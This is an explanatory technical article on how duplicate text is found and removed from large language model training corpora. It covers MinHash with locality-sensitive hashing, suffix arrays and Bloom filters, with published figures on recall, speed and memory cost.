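# Deduplication of large language model training corpora and its costs

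## Duplicate text in training data and how it is classified

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text called its training corpus. Recent corpora run to trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages, and much of the text on those pages also appears elsewhere on the web. Deduplication means removing these repeats before training. Most developers remove duplicate pages, but they differ on what counts as a duplicate, how thoroughly to search for duplicates, and how many copies to keep. Finding two pages with the same text takes little computation, but finding a paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages takes far more, and many developers do it only in part.

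### From crawl to corpus

Developers usually build training corpora from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes dated crawls of the web, called snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI started with 104 snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents, and produced the training corpus for a family of models. The institute released the corpus together with the models.

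The first step is to extract the text, which means removing a web page's code and keeping what a person would read. This step affects how many duplicates there will be. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, avoids it because menus and boilerplate remain in it. A menu left in the text recurs on every page of its site.

The Olmo developers then filtered out spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, documents full of internal repetition and non-English documents, which left 38.8 billion documents. They deduplicated these in three passes. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near copies left 9.8 billion. The last pass cut repeated strings of 500 bytes or more out of the remaining documents, which removed 14% of the text but hardly changed the number of documents. Finally, the developers sorted the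 remaining web text by topic and quality, discarded the weakest part and sampled from the rest, repeating the best pages up to seven times.

The order of these steps varies. Reflection, an American AI company, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it removed exact copies right after extraction, which reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion. It then removed near copies, which reduced the English and technical part of the corpus from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. It applied its quality filters after that, which left 9.7 trillion. The two sets of percentages are hard to compare because the other developer deduplicated text that had already been filtered, while Reflection deduplicated nearly everything. In both cases, though, more than half the documents were duplicates.

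### Why web text repeats

The most obvious cause of duplicate text is that crawlers return to the same pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that kept only the most recent copy of each page. Fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 had no later duplicate, and for pages from around 2020 the figure was below 20%. The figure is lower for older pages partly because of the rule of keeping the newest copy, which removes a page if any later crawl has fetched it again.

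Other copies appear at different web addresses. Some sites mirror others, changing only the advertisements or navigation bars, and news outlets carry one another's stories. Shared stories are a frequent source of the near-duplicates that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in news corpora in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. People also copy and paste text, then edit it. In *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia*, Weissman, Ayhan and colleagues (2014) searched the English Wikipedia for closely matching sentences and sorted a sample of 2,094 groups by hand. About 45% of the groups held identical sentences, 30% held sentences built on a common template, and 13.5% held sentences that differed only in light copyediting. In almost 6%, the copies had come to contradict each other. For example, one article gave Bulgaria's population in the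 early twentieth century as 7 million, while another gave it as 4.5 million in an otherwise identical sentence.

Much repetition also survives the removal of duplicate pages, because it lies inside pages that are otherwise distinct. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues, all at the Chinese company Tencent, counted how often each line recurred in a corpus from which they had already removed near-duplicate documents. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text, lines with two to four occurrences 21.8%, and lines with more than twenty 11.1%. When the team read samples, the very frequent lines were mostly templates, navigation elements, advertisements, and copyright and licence notices. The rarer repeats were a mix of ordinary paragraphs, quotations, successive versions of a text,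 and local reposts. The team read only representative groups, so there are no exact proportions for these types, but the samples suggest that a repeat's frequency is a clue to its worth.

### Four kinds of duplicate

Duplicates differ in the unit that repeats, which may be a document or a passage, and in how closely the copies match.

Exact duplicate documents have the same text from beginning to end. A developer finds them by computing a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text, and looking for repeated fingerprints. Changing a single character yields a different fingerprint, so the test misses documents that differ even slightly. Documents on different subjects still count as duplicates if their text is identical. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) reports that 48 articles on different municipalities have identical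 text in the Wikipedia written in Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

Near-duplicate documents share most of their text. To put a number on "most", developers break each document into n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. This is the number of n-grams that both texts contain divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

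The result runs from 0, for texts with no n-gram in common, to 1, for texts with the same set of n-grams. Take these two sentences:

- Pommereuil is a commune in the Nord department in northern France.
- Beauvais is a commune in the Oise department in northern France.

Each sentence has eleven words and so nine 3-grams. One 3-gram contains the name at the start and three contain the department name in the middle, so these four differ between the sentences. The other five are the same ("is a commune", "a commune in", "commune in the", "department in northern", "in northern France"). The two sentences together have 9 + 9 − 5 = 13 distinct 3-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/13, or about 0.38. With 5-grams, they share only "is a commune in the", and the similarity falls to 1/13, or about 0.08.

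Changing a word lowers Jaccard similarity more in a short text than in a long one. Ten scattered one-word changes in a page of 1,000 words alter at most 50 of its 996 5-grams, which leaves a similarity of about 0.90. Even so, a Jaccard score means little without the length of the n-grams used to compute it.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If each word is one token, the distance between the sentences above is two.

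A repeated passage is a line, paragraph or other stretch of text that recurs in documents that may have nothing else in common. It can be an exact duplicate or a fuzzy duplicate, in which some tokens have been changed, added or reordered. Jaccard similarity between whole documents is a poor guide to whether they share a repeated passage. If two pages of 1,000 words share only a licence notice of 150 words, their similarity on 5-grams is about 0.08, too low for any sensible threshold to pair them. Conversely, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes pages built on one template whose common stretches are all shorter than 50 tokens. Such pages can be near-duplicates, yet an exact search with a 50-token minimum would find no repeated passage in them.

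Semantic duplicates carry the same content in different words or in another language. They may share no n-grams, so finding them requires comparing meaning. Tests that compare wording also miss some pairs that are not paraphrases or translations. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which documents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, describes works that appear in the corpus both as a clean transcription and as a machine-read scan in period spelling. Spelling differences and scanning errors leave the two versions with few n-grams in common.

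### A hard case: one template, many places

Wikipedia's articles on small French communes show that the boundaries between types of duplicate are unclear. The articles on Pommereuil, Thun-Saint-Martin and Saint-Remy-du-Nord all open with the same sentence apart from the name, then give a box with the mayor, area, elevation and population, and describe the coat of arms. They are neither exact duplicates nor semantic duplicates, because the facts differ. For example, Saint-Remy-du-Nord had 1,054 inhabitants in 2023 and Thun-Saint-Martin had 543. The opening sentence is too short to count as a repeated passage if the minimum is 50 tokens.

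Whether the articles on Pommereuil and Thun-Saint-Martin count as near-duplicates depends on the settings. Their opening sentences share eight of ten distinct 3-grams, a similarity of 0.8. Škorić and Palma (2026), in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora*, note pairs of articles starting at a similarity of 0.5. *Wieszcz-XIX* uses a threshold of 0.8, and Tatariya and colleagues use 0.85. Text extraction also matters, because the figures in the box interrupt the shared n-grams if they stay in the text. Wang and colleagues replace numbers with a placeholder before matching, which would make two such lines of figures identical.

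In the non-English Wikipedias, Tatariya and colleagues found that their 0.85 test affected 28% of all articles but only 8% of the characters, so these articles were mostly short. The share of articles affected reached 35% in Dutch, 47% in Swedish and 80% in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines in which bots wrote much of the encyclopedia. Škorić and Palma filtered seven South Slavic Wikipedias, scoring each article by its resemblance to its three closest matches. They deleted every article above a cut-off, without keeping one example of each template. The Serbian Wikipedia fell from 528,932 articles to 224,439, while the Bulgarian one lost only about one article in twenty.

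Removing templated articles also removes facts. Tatariya and colleagues show three articles on Philippine regions that differ in little besides the region's name, population, number of households and area. A pipeline that keeps only one of them discards the census figures for the other two. Developers accept this loss because a model learns nothing more from the template after the first few encounters, and because thousands of copies distort the language in the corpus. After filtering, the frequencies of common words in the Serbian Wikipedia were much closer to those in a general corpus of Serbian. Tatariya and colleagues also trained models on filtered and unfiltered text, and those trained on filtered text largely matched or beat the others. This is decent evidence that the models lost little general ability, but it doesn't show whether they lost specific facts, such as the population of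 Ilocos.

### Why developers remove repeats, and why they keep some

One reason to remove duplicates is that training on each token takes computation, and a model gains little from the ten-thousandth copy of a cookie notice.

A model is also much more likely to memorise a passage verbatim when the passage occurs several times in its corpus, and a user may then be able to extract it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, name private information and copyrighted text as the main worries.

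Duplicates also make tests less reliable. Developers hold back part of a corpus to test how well the model predicts text it has not read, but if a held-back page also appears in the training data, predicting it becomes a test of memory. The *Wieszcz-XIX* developers removed duplicates for this reason, although they found only 418 to delete in a corpus of 298,102 documents, about 0.2% of the text.

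Questions from public benchmarks leak into training text in the same way, often as a few lines in a long page. Reflection handles them separately from ordinary deduplication, removing any training document that contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-grams. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this measure divides by the number of distinct 13-grams in the test item alone, so a long surrounding page does not lower the score.

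Keeping only one copy of everything is not necessarily best. Good text is scarce relative to the size of modern training runs, so developers repeat it on purpose. Beam's corpus has 13.7 trillion unique tokens, but the model trained on 23.8 trillion, an average of 1.73 passes over the whole corpus and 2.32 over the code. The Olmo developers also treat the number of copies on the web as a weak sign of quality, since people tend to copy what they value. They still removed nearly all repeats so that they could choose which pages to repeat. Removing repeated passages inside documents can also delete quotations, leaving a page that discusses words no longer there.

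### One passage on 1,000 pages

A single example makes it easier to compare methods. Suppose that a passage of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, appears on 1,000 web pages. It might be a licence notice, a piece of a press release, or a text that somebody has planted in the hope that a model will learn it. There are four versions of the case:

- (a) All 1,000 pages are copies of one page, and the passage is part of it.
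- (b) The passage is word for word the same everywhere, but the pages around it differ.
- (c) The pages differ, and so do a few words of the passage in each copy.
- (d) The pages differ, and each one paraphrases the passage.

Version (a) involves duplicate documents. They are exact duplicates if extraction yields the same text each time, and near-duplicates if a date or a menu varies. The passage is repeated exactly in (b), and is a fuzzy duplicate in (c) and a semantic duplicate in (d).

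The amount of text is tiny in every version. All 1,000 copies come to about 100,000 tokens, or one in 59 million tokens of a training run the size of Olmo 3's (5.93 trillion tokens), so they waste very little computation. The passage's effect on the model depends on how many copies a method groups together as duplicates, how many its retention rule then keeps, and what the model learns from those that remain.

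## Finding near-duplicate documents with MinHash

A corpus of ten billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared every pair among three million Common Crawl pages on a 32-core machine. This took five days, even though they compared short numerical summaries, which is much faster than comparing the text. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so comparing every pair among ten billion documents would take the same machine about 150,000 years.

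To find near-duplicates, developers compare only documents that are likely to be similar instead of every pair. The usual method combines MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items so that similar ones tend to end up together. Andrei Broder published MinHash in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to drop duplicate pages.

### From n-grams to signatures

The program first breaks each document into a set of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used runs of five words for FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Other developers use runs of characters. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports using 24 characters for a mathematical corpus, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports using five for a multilingual one. Five characters are often less than a word, so even unrelated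 pages share many such runs. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore much easier to reach with runs of five characters than with runs of five words.

A hash function then turns each n-gram into a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for the document. It repeats this with other hash functions, 112 in all for FineWeb, and the list of smallest numbers is the document's signature. At four bytes per number, FineWeb's signature takes 448 bytes, however long the document is.

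Signatures are useful because two documents have the same minimum with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. Take the sentences on Pommereuil and Beauvais, which have 13 distinct 3-grams between them and share five. A hash function in effect shuffles the 13, and each is equally likely to come out lowest. If the lowest is one of the five shared 3-grams, it is the minimum for both sentences, and the minima agree. If it is one of the other eight, it occurs in only one sentence, and the other sentence must have a higher minimum. The minima therefore agree with probability 5/13. In general, apart from the rare case where two n-grams hash to the same number:

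P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = J(A, B)

A single hash function shows only whether two documents' minimum hash values match. With k functions, the share of positions at which the two signatures agree estimates the documents' Jaccard similarity J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). For 112 functions and a true similarity of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.04. Halving it requires four times as many functions.

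### Bands and candidate pairs

Signatures make each comparison fast, but there are still 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, and locality-sensitive hashing avoids nearly all of them. The program splits each signature into b bands of r numbers, usually called rows. FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8 rows, so two documents become a candidate pair if all eight numbers match in at least one band. The program turns each band into a single key and puts documents with the same key into the same bucket. This takes 14 keys per document and no pairwise comparisons.

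The chance that two documents become a candidate pair follows from their similarity s. All r numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. Hence:

P(candidate pair) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With FineWeb's settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.75 match in any given band with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The probability that they match in at least one of the 14 bands is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or about 77%. At a similarity of 0.5, the probability of a match is 1/256 for each band and about 5% overall. The overall probability rises fastest near a similarity of (1/b)^(1/r), which is about 0.72 for b = 14 bands of r = 8 hashes.

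Adding rows makes a match less likely, and adding bands makes it more likely. Adding both gives a sharper division between similar and dissimilar pairs, but takes more hashing. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, contrasts its own 112 hashes with the 9,000 of the RefinedWeb corpus. The formula gives these match probabilities for three published settings:

| Corpus | Bands × rows | Hashes | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
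|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | 112 | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% | >99.9% |
| RefinedWeb | 450 × 20 | 9,000 | 0.04% | 30% | 76% | 99.5% | >99.9% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 20 × 13 | 260 | 0.2% | 18% | 38% | 68% | 99.7% |

RefinedWeb's settings are better at telling a similarity of 0.7 from 0.8, but they need 80 times as many hashes as FineWeb's. The table also shows that developers use the word "threshold" loosely. *Nemotron-CC-Math* gives its target as a similarity of 0.8, yet its settings miss about a third of the pairs at exactly 0.8.

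The formula gives the chance that two particular pages match, but a page in a large group of near-duplicates is much more likely to match at least one of the others. Suppose that 1,000 pages share a template that supplies six-sevenths of each page's n-grams, and the rest of each page is unique. Any two of them have a similarity of 0.75 and a 77% chance of matching. But a page lands in the same bucket as other pages whenever all eight minima in some band come from the template, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − (6/7)⁸)¹⁴, or about 99%. If the template supplies only two-thirds of each page, any two pages have a 5% chance of matching, but each page has about a 43% chance of matching at least one other. This makes MinHash more likely to remove templated pages, including ones a developer might have wanted to keep.

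### From candidate pairs to deletions

Penedo and colleagues treat every candidate pair as duplicates. Other pipelines check the candidates first. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* estimates each pair's similarity from the full signatures and accepts only pairs at 0.8 or above. Reflection's pipeline, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, computes the edit distance between the two documents, which accounts for word order across the whole text. For very long documents and highly repetitive groups, it sometimes skips this check and removes the document with the lower rank for source and quality. Reflection designed the pipeline for speed and recall (the share of true duplicates it finds), and accepts that it will delete some documents wrongly.

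Checking candidate pairs cannot recover near-duplicates that no band matched, so the choice of bands and rows limits the recall of every later step.

Most pipelines then join matching pairs into groups. If A and B both match C, all three go into one group, even if A and B do not match each other. This chaining catches some pairs that the bands missed, but it can also link documents that have little in common through a series of intermediate ones. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept one random document from each group. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) chose not to chain matches in *PUFFER* because common boilerplate would link documents into enormous groups, which would also take too much memory. Their system goes through the bands one at a time and keeps only the first document with each key.

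### Where the cost lies

A page of 1,000 words has 996 5-grams. Passing each through 112 hash functions takes more than 110,000 hash computations, and the page must then be added to an index of band keys. If the work runs on a cluster, the system must also bring together documents with the same key that start out on different machines.

Published timings differ on which step is slowest. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding documents to the index and looking them up took more than 85% of the running time of a standard implementation. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that computing the signatures took 86% of the time in code built on the same Python library. The settings probably explain part of the difference. Khan and colleagues hashed single words, and a long document has far fewer distinct words than distinct 5-grams.

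Recent systems reduce different parts of the cost. LSHBloom saves space by replacing the index with one Bloom filter per band. A Bloom filter is a compact array of bits that records which keys have already occurred, but it occasionally produces a false match.

SEDD, first released as FED, runs MinHash deduplication on graphics processors (GPUs). It hashes faster by reusing most of the calculation for one n-gram in the next, since the two overlap almost completely. It also moves less data between processors. Son and colleagues compared it with NeMo Curator, the NVIDIA GPU toolkit that *Nemotron-CC-Math* used. NeMo Curator rearranges the dataset by bucket and writes intermediate results to disk. SEDD leaves the signatures in place and streams the ones it needs, fetching the next batch while the GPU compares the current one. On 30 million news articles with four GPUs, this reduced the data moved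 from 3.45 terabytes to 0.4 and the transfer time from 188 seconds to 36.

FOLD and PUFFER are designed for growing corpora, so that developers don't have to reprocess old documents with every new crawl. FOLD links each document to its nearest neighbours in a graph. To test a new document, it follows links towards the most similar documents and compares the new one only with those it reaches. PUFFER keeps the band keys in sorted files on disk, where a binary search finds a key quickly without loading the whole index into memory.

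| System | Hardware | Corpus | Speed | Comparison | Duplicates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSHBloom, by Khan and colleagues | One 32-core machine | 39 million academic papers | 3 hours | Standard MinHash index: over 37 hours | 70–90% in a labelled test, like the standard index |
| SEDD, by Son and colleagues | 4 V100 GPUs | 30 million news articles | 2.3 minutes | NeMo Curator, same GPUs: 17 minutes; SlimPajama's code on 64 logical CPU cores: 5.9 hours | 97% of those found by comparing all pairs in a sample of 1 million |
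| SEDD, larger run | 32 V100 GPUs | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 hours | None | Not measured |
| FOLD, by Bore and colleagues | One 32-core machine | Four corpora of about 30 million documents | 220–551 documents per second at full size | IBM's Data Prep Kit, Milvus and FAISS: see below | 94–97% of those found by Data Prep Kit |
| PUFFER, by Yang and colleagues | Eight machines | 2.5 billion documents, about 10 trillion tokens | About 5 hours | None for the full run | Same matches as ordinary MinHash in a controlled test |

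The recall figures use different baselines. Khan and colleagues measured against known duplicates, which they made by extracting the same paper with different software or cutting it short. Some of these copies differ a great deal, so even a perfect implementation of MinHash would miss some. Son and colleagues measured against a comparison of all signatures, so their figure counts only the duplicates lost to the bands and the faster hashing. Bore and colleagues measured against Data Prep Kit, which is itself approximate. On three million Common Crawl pages, Data Prep Kit found 92% of the duplicates that comparing every pair found, in two hours instead of five days. If FOLD also misses everything that Data Prep Kit misses, its 97% recall on Common Crawl falls to about 89% when measured against comparing every pair.

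The gains in speed also depend on the comparison. LSHBloom ran 12 times faster than the standard index, but it would probably have been only slightly faster if one slow Python routine had not been rewritten in Rust, which made LSHBloom 11 times faster than its earlier version. The saving in disk space owes more to the design. LSHBloom's index took 11 gigabytes, compared with more than 200 for the standard one. However, a Bloom filter's size has to be set in advance. When Yang and colleagues added more documents than LSHBloom's filters had room for, it flagged more and more unique documents as duplicates.

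Son and colleagues compared SEDD with NeMo Curator in the mode that checks candidate pairs. They did not time NeMo Curator's simpler mode, which relies on the buckets alone. The comparison is fair, since SEDD also checks its candidates, but a developer willing to skip the check might see a smaller gain from SEDD. The slow CPU code was the most accurate. In the sample of one million articles, comparing all pairs flagged 289,229 documents as duplicates, the CPU code 288,683 and SEDD 283,264. SEDD's loss of about two percentage points is small given that it ran 158 times faster. Its run on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 93 GPU-hours, 87% of them spent on comparisons within buckets, because SEDD compares every pair in a bucket, while the older code compares each document only with the first one.

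FOLD's main advantage is that it slows down little as the corpus grows. On one corpus of short texts, Data Prep Kit's speed fell from 7,823 documents per second to 139 as the corpus grew to 30 million documents. Milvus, a database for similarity search, slowed down less but found only 47% to 75% of the duplicates. A graph search with the FAISS library stayed fast but found as few as 10%. It missed duplicates because most documents have almost nothing in common, so their estimated similarities are often tied, which leaves the search no basis for choosing its next step. Bore and colleagues break the ties by converting each signature into a string of 4,096 bits, where chance overlaps make the scores differ slightly.

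FOLD is still slow for a whole web corpus. At 551 documents per second, one machine would take about seven months to process ten billion documents. Memory is also an obstacle. FOLD's code was not yet public when Yang and colleagues ran their tests, so they built a graph with the same settings, and it passed their limit of 900 gibibytes before it reached 450 million documents. PUFFER indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours in a single process, while LSHBloom indexed 600 million in ten hours. Neither timing includes computing the signatures, which would take nearly five days for a billion documents at the speed of the standard Python library in these tests. The five-hour run in the table includes every step, so it is a better guide to the total running time.

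### A passage shared by different pages

These systems make near-duplicate documents cheap to find, but they do not help with a passage that recurs on otherwise different pages. In version (b) of the example, 1,000 different pages contain the same 100-token passage. Let each page be 1,000 tokens long. The passage accounts for 96 of a page's 996 5-grams, so two pages share 96 of 1,896 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of about 0.05. With FineWeb's settings, the probability that they become a candidate pair is:

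1 − (1 − 0.0506⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The 1,000 pages form 499,500 pairs, and the chance that the passage makes even one pair match is at most about 3 in 10,000. Document-level deduplication will therefore almost certainly leave all 1,000 copies of the passage in place. In versions (c) and (d), where the wording of the passage also varies, the pages have even less in common. MinHash finds the duplicates only in version (a), where the whole page is a copy, and there it finds nearly all of them.

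MinHash is likely to match two pages that share a passage only if the passage makes up most of each page. Two pages of equal length have an even chance of matching when about 81% of each page's 5-grams are shared. A 100-token passage reaches that share only on pages of about 120 tokens or fewer.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the passage would produce too many candidate pairs to check in a reasonable time. If the 112 hashes form 112 bands of one row each, two pages with a similarity of 0.05 match 99.7% of the time. But two pages of 1,000 tokens that share a single 5-gram, such as "at the end of the", would also match about 5% of the time. If that phrase occurred on 1% of ten billion pages, it alone would produce nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ candidate pairs. An accurate check would also reject the pages with the shared passage, because the pages as a whole are different.

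Accepting such pairs without a check would be worse, because MinHash pipelines delete whole documents. Keeping only one of the 1,000 pages would remove 99,900 tokens of the repeated passage and 899,100 tokens of other text, most of which may occur nowhere else.

Reflection's test for leaked benchmark questions finds short texts inside long pages, but only because its developers know the questions in advance and can index them. No such list exists for ordinary repeated passages, and any part of any page might be repeated elsewhere.

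## Finding repeated passages inside documents, and why it costs more

Comparing whole documents treats each page as one item, with a signature that takes 448 bytes at FineWeb's settings. A repeated passage can start at any token and run to any length, so a program searching for passages has to consider every position in the corpus. Ten billion pages of 1,500 tokens each contain 15 trillion positions. Storing one six-byte number per position takes 90 terabytes (TB), compared with about 4.5 TB for the signatures of all the pages.

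Comparing every pair of pages would take too long. The standard technique, local alignment, finds the best-matching stretches of two texts by filling in a grid with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other. *FindMyText* (2026), which presents a way to check whether a web corpus contains a given text, rejects alignment for large corpora because the computation typically grows with the square of the texts' length. Aligning two pages of 1,500 tokens means filling 2.25 million cells, so a machine that filled a trillion cells per second would need about 3.6 million years to align every pair among ten billion pages.

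Calculating an edit distance can take just as many steps, so Lee and colleagues calculated it only for pairs of documents that MinHash had already matched. That shortcut does not help with passages, since MinHash almost never matches two long pages that share only a paragraph. Most developers therefore look for identical pieces of text, which a program can find by sorting or hashing, without comparing any two pages.

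### Suffix arrays

A suffix is all the text from a given position to the end. To build a suffix array, a program joins the documents into one long string and lists every position in the alphabetical order of the suffixes that start there. For the string "banana", the list is:

| Position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

Positions 4 and 2 are neighbours because both suffixes begin with "ana", the longest string that occurs twice. In a corpus, sorting also puts all the copies of a passage next to each other. The program goes down the list once, compares each suffix with the next, and records every pair that begins with the same text for at least a minimum length. If a passage has 1,000 copies, 999 comparisons find them all, whereas comparing every pair of copies would take 499,500. The passage can begin mid-sentence and be any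 length from the minimum up.

The drawback is the size of the array. At roughly four bytes per token, fifteen trillion tokens of English take up about 60 TB. Each of those 60 trillion bytes needs a six-byte entry, because a five-byte number can distinguish only about 1.1 trillion positions, so the array takes 360 TB. Including only the positions where a token begins would reduce this to 90 TB.

Lee and colleagues developed a version for training corpora and ran it on C4, a cleaned set of 360 million web pages. They used one cloud machine with 96 processor cores and 768 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The program split the text into parts, sorted each one and merged the results. The parts overlapped slightly so that repeats at the boundaries would not be cut short. Building the array took less than 12 hours, and finding and removing the repeats took less than another hour. The array took up 1.5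 TB, about eight bytes per token, but the program could read it from disk, so only the text had to fit in memory.

This took about 1,000 processor-hours, which is very little compared with the computing time needed to train a model. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 86 times as large as C4, so the processing time would still be manageable if it grew in proportion. Memory is the bigger obstacle. Sixty terabytes of text would fill the memory of 78 such machines, and comparing two suffixes would often mean fetching text from another machine.

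Developers get around this by splitting the corpus into shards and building a separate array for each. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute's developers had about 42 TB of text left after removing duplicate documents, which would have needed a single array of about 255 TB. Splitting the text into 57 shards reduced each array to about 3.7 TB. However, the program never compares copies in different shards, so the number of copies that survive depends on the number of shards.

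Compression can also shrink the index. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine built on the FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array. Its index of 45.6 TB of text takes up 20.1 TB and took about 50 machine-days to build. Searching it is slower, with each query taking on the order of a second. That is fast enough to count the copies of a known passage, such as a benchmark question, but deduplication has to find repeated passages that aren't known in advance. Looking up 15 trillion positions one after another at that speed would take about 475,000 years.

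### The 50-token minimum

A suffix array finds repeats of every length, including ordinary phrases, so the developer has to decide how long a repeat must be to count. Many pipelines use 50 tokens, a threshold from Lee and colleagues. They measured how often strings of different lengths had an identical copy elsewhere in the same corpus. Repeats shorter than 10 tokens were very common, and the frequency levelled off beyond that. They then read a number of 25-token matches, found no coincidences, and doubled the length to leave a wide margin for error.

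Fifty tokens is therefore a cautious choice, and many real copies of 25 to 49 tokens probably stay in the corpus. The 500-byte minimum for Olmo 3 is higher, at about 125 tokens of English. The 100-token passage in the running example is about 400 bytes, so that search would not have found it even if all 1,000 copies had been in one shard.

Lee and colleagues applied the 50-token rule to four corpora and compared it with a MinHash search for near-duplicate documents:

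| Corpus | Contents | Tokens in repeated strings | Near-duplicate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 7.18% | 3.04% |
| RealNews | News articles | 19.4% | 13.63% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 2.76% | 0.39% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 0.76% | 4.86% |

The passage search found more duplicate text than MinHash in every corpus except LM1B, where 90% of the documents are shorter than 50 tokens and so cannot contain a match. In C4, 77% of the documents that MinHash marked for removal also contained a repeated 50-token string.

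To measure how deduplication affected copying, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4 and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token string that also appeared in the training data. After one pass over the data, 1.926% of the tokens from the model trained on the original corpus were copied. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.189%, and removing repeated passages instead reduced it to 0.138%. At least in C4, document-level deduplication alone achieved most of the reduction.

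The test used the same 50-token length as the removal rule, so it could not detect shorter or slightly altered copying. In a looser test, the team gave the models the first 32 tokens of a document and checked whether the continuation closely resembled the original. For training documents with duplicates, the model trained on the original corpus reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models did so less often, but they still copied documents that had duplicates more often than documents that had none.

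### Bloom filters over n-grams

A Bloom filter needs far less memory because it records only whether a piece of text has occurred before. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one bit in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check an n-gram, the program looks at the bits that the same functions pick. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is definitely new. If all are 1, the n-gram has probably occurred before, but other n-grams may have set those bits by chance.

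The memory needed depends on the number of items and on the rate of false matches, p, that the developer will accept. Khan and colleagues give the standard formula for the total number of bits, which works out per item as:

bits per item = 1.44 × log₂(1/p)

A Bloom filter with a false-match rate of 1% needs 9.6 bits per n-gram, whatever the n-gram's length. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has almost as many n-grams, so if they are all different, the filter takes about 18 TB. A rate of 0.1% requires 14.4 bits per n-gram, or 27 TB. Both sizes are a small fraction of the 360 TB that a full suffix array needs, but still more than the memory of any ordinary server.

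The developer also has to estimate the number of n-grams before starting, because counting them all in a large corpus takes a lot of computation. In their tests of such filters, Khan and colleagues counted the n-grams in 1,000 random documents and scaled up the count.

Developers usually apply the filter one paragraph at a time. The program checks all the n-grams in a paragraph, deletes the paragraph if enough of them have occurred before, and otherwise adds them to the filter. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a widely used web corpus, notes that this defines a duplicate differently from MinHash. MinHash compares one document with another, while the filter compares a document with all the text added so far. The program can therefore delete a paragraph that appears on no other page if its n-grams have already appeared across many different pages.

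In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran two Common Crawl snapshots from late 2025 through a shared filter, so they could catch text that appeared in both. Their program deleted a paragraph if more than 80% of its n-grams were already in the filter, and deleted the whole document if enough of its paragraphs were duplicates. This cut the text by 34%, from 601.9 billion tokens to about 398 billion.

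They also tested how accurate the filter had to be by varying the target rate of false matches and the number of n-grams they planned for:

| Target false-match rate | N-grams planned for | Filter size | Bits set to 1 at the end | Text kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³ | 30 billion | 216 GB | 91% | 944 GB | 2 h 15 min |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70 billion | 234 GB | 72% | 944 GB | 54 min |
| 10⁻³ | 100 billion | 179 GB | 52% | 944 GB | 37 min |
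| 10⁻³ | 30 billion | 50 GB | 91% | 936 GB | 42 min |
| 10⁻¹ | 70 billion | 39 GB | 71% | 939 GB | 30 min |
| 10⁻¹ | 30 billion | Not given | Not given | 865 GB | Not given |

Accepting one false match in a thousand did not change the amount of text kept, as long as the filter was big enough. The final share of bits set to 1 suggests that the test text contained roughly 105 billion distinct n-grams, so a filter planned for 30 billion was much too small. A filter designed for a false-match rate of 10⁻³ usually has ten hash functions. If 91% of its bits are 1, all ten bits for a new n-gram are already set about 39% of the time, which produces a false match at that rate instead of 0.1%.

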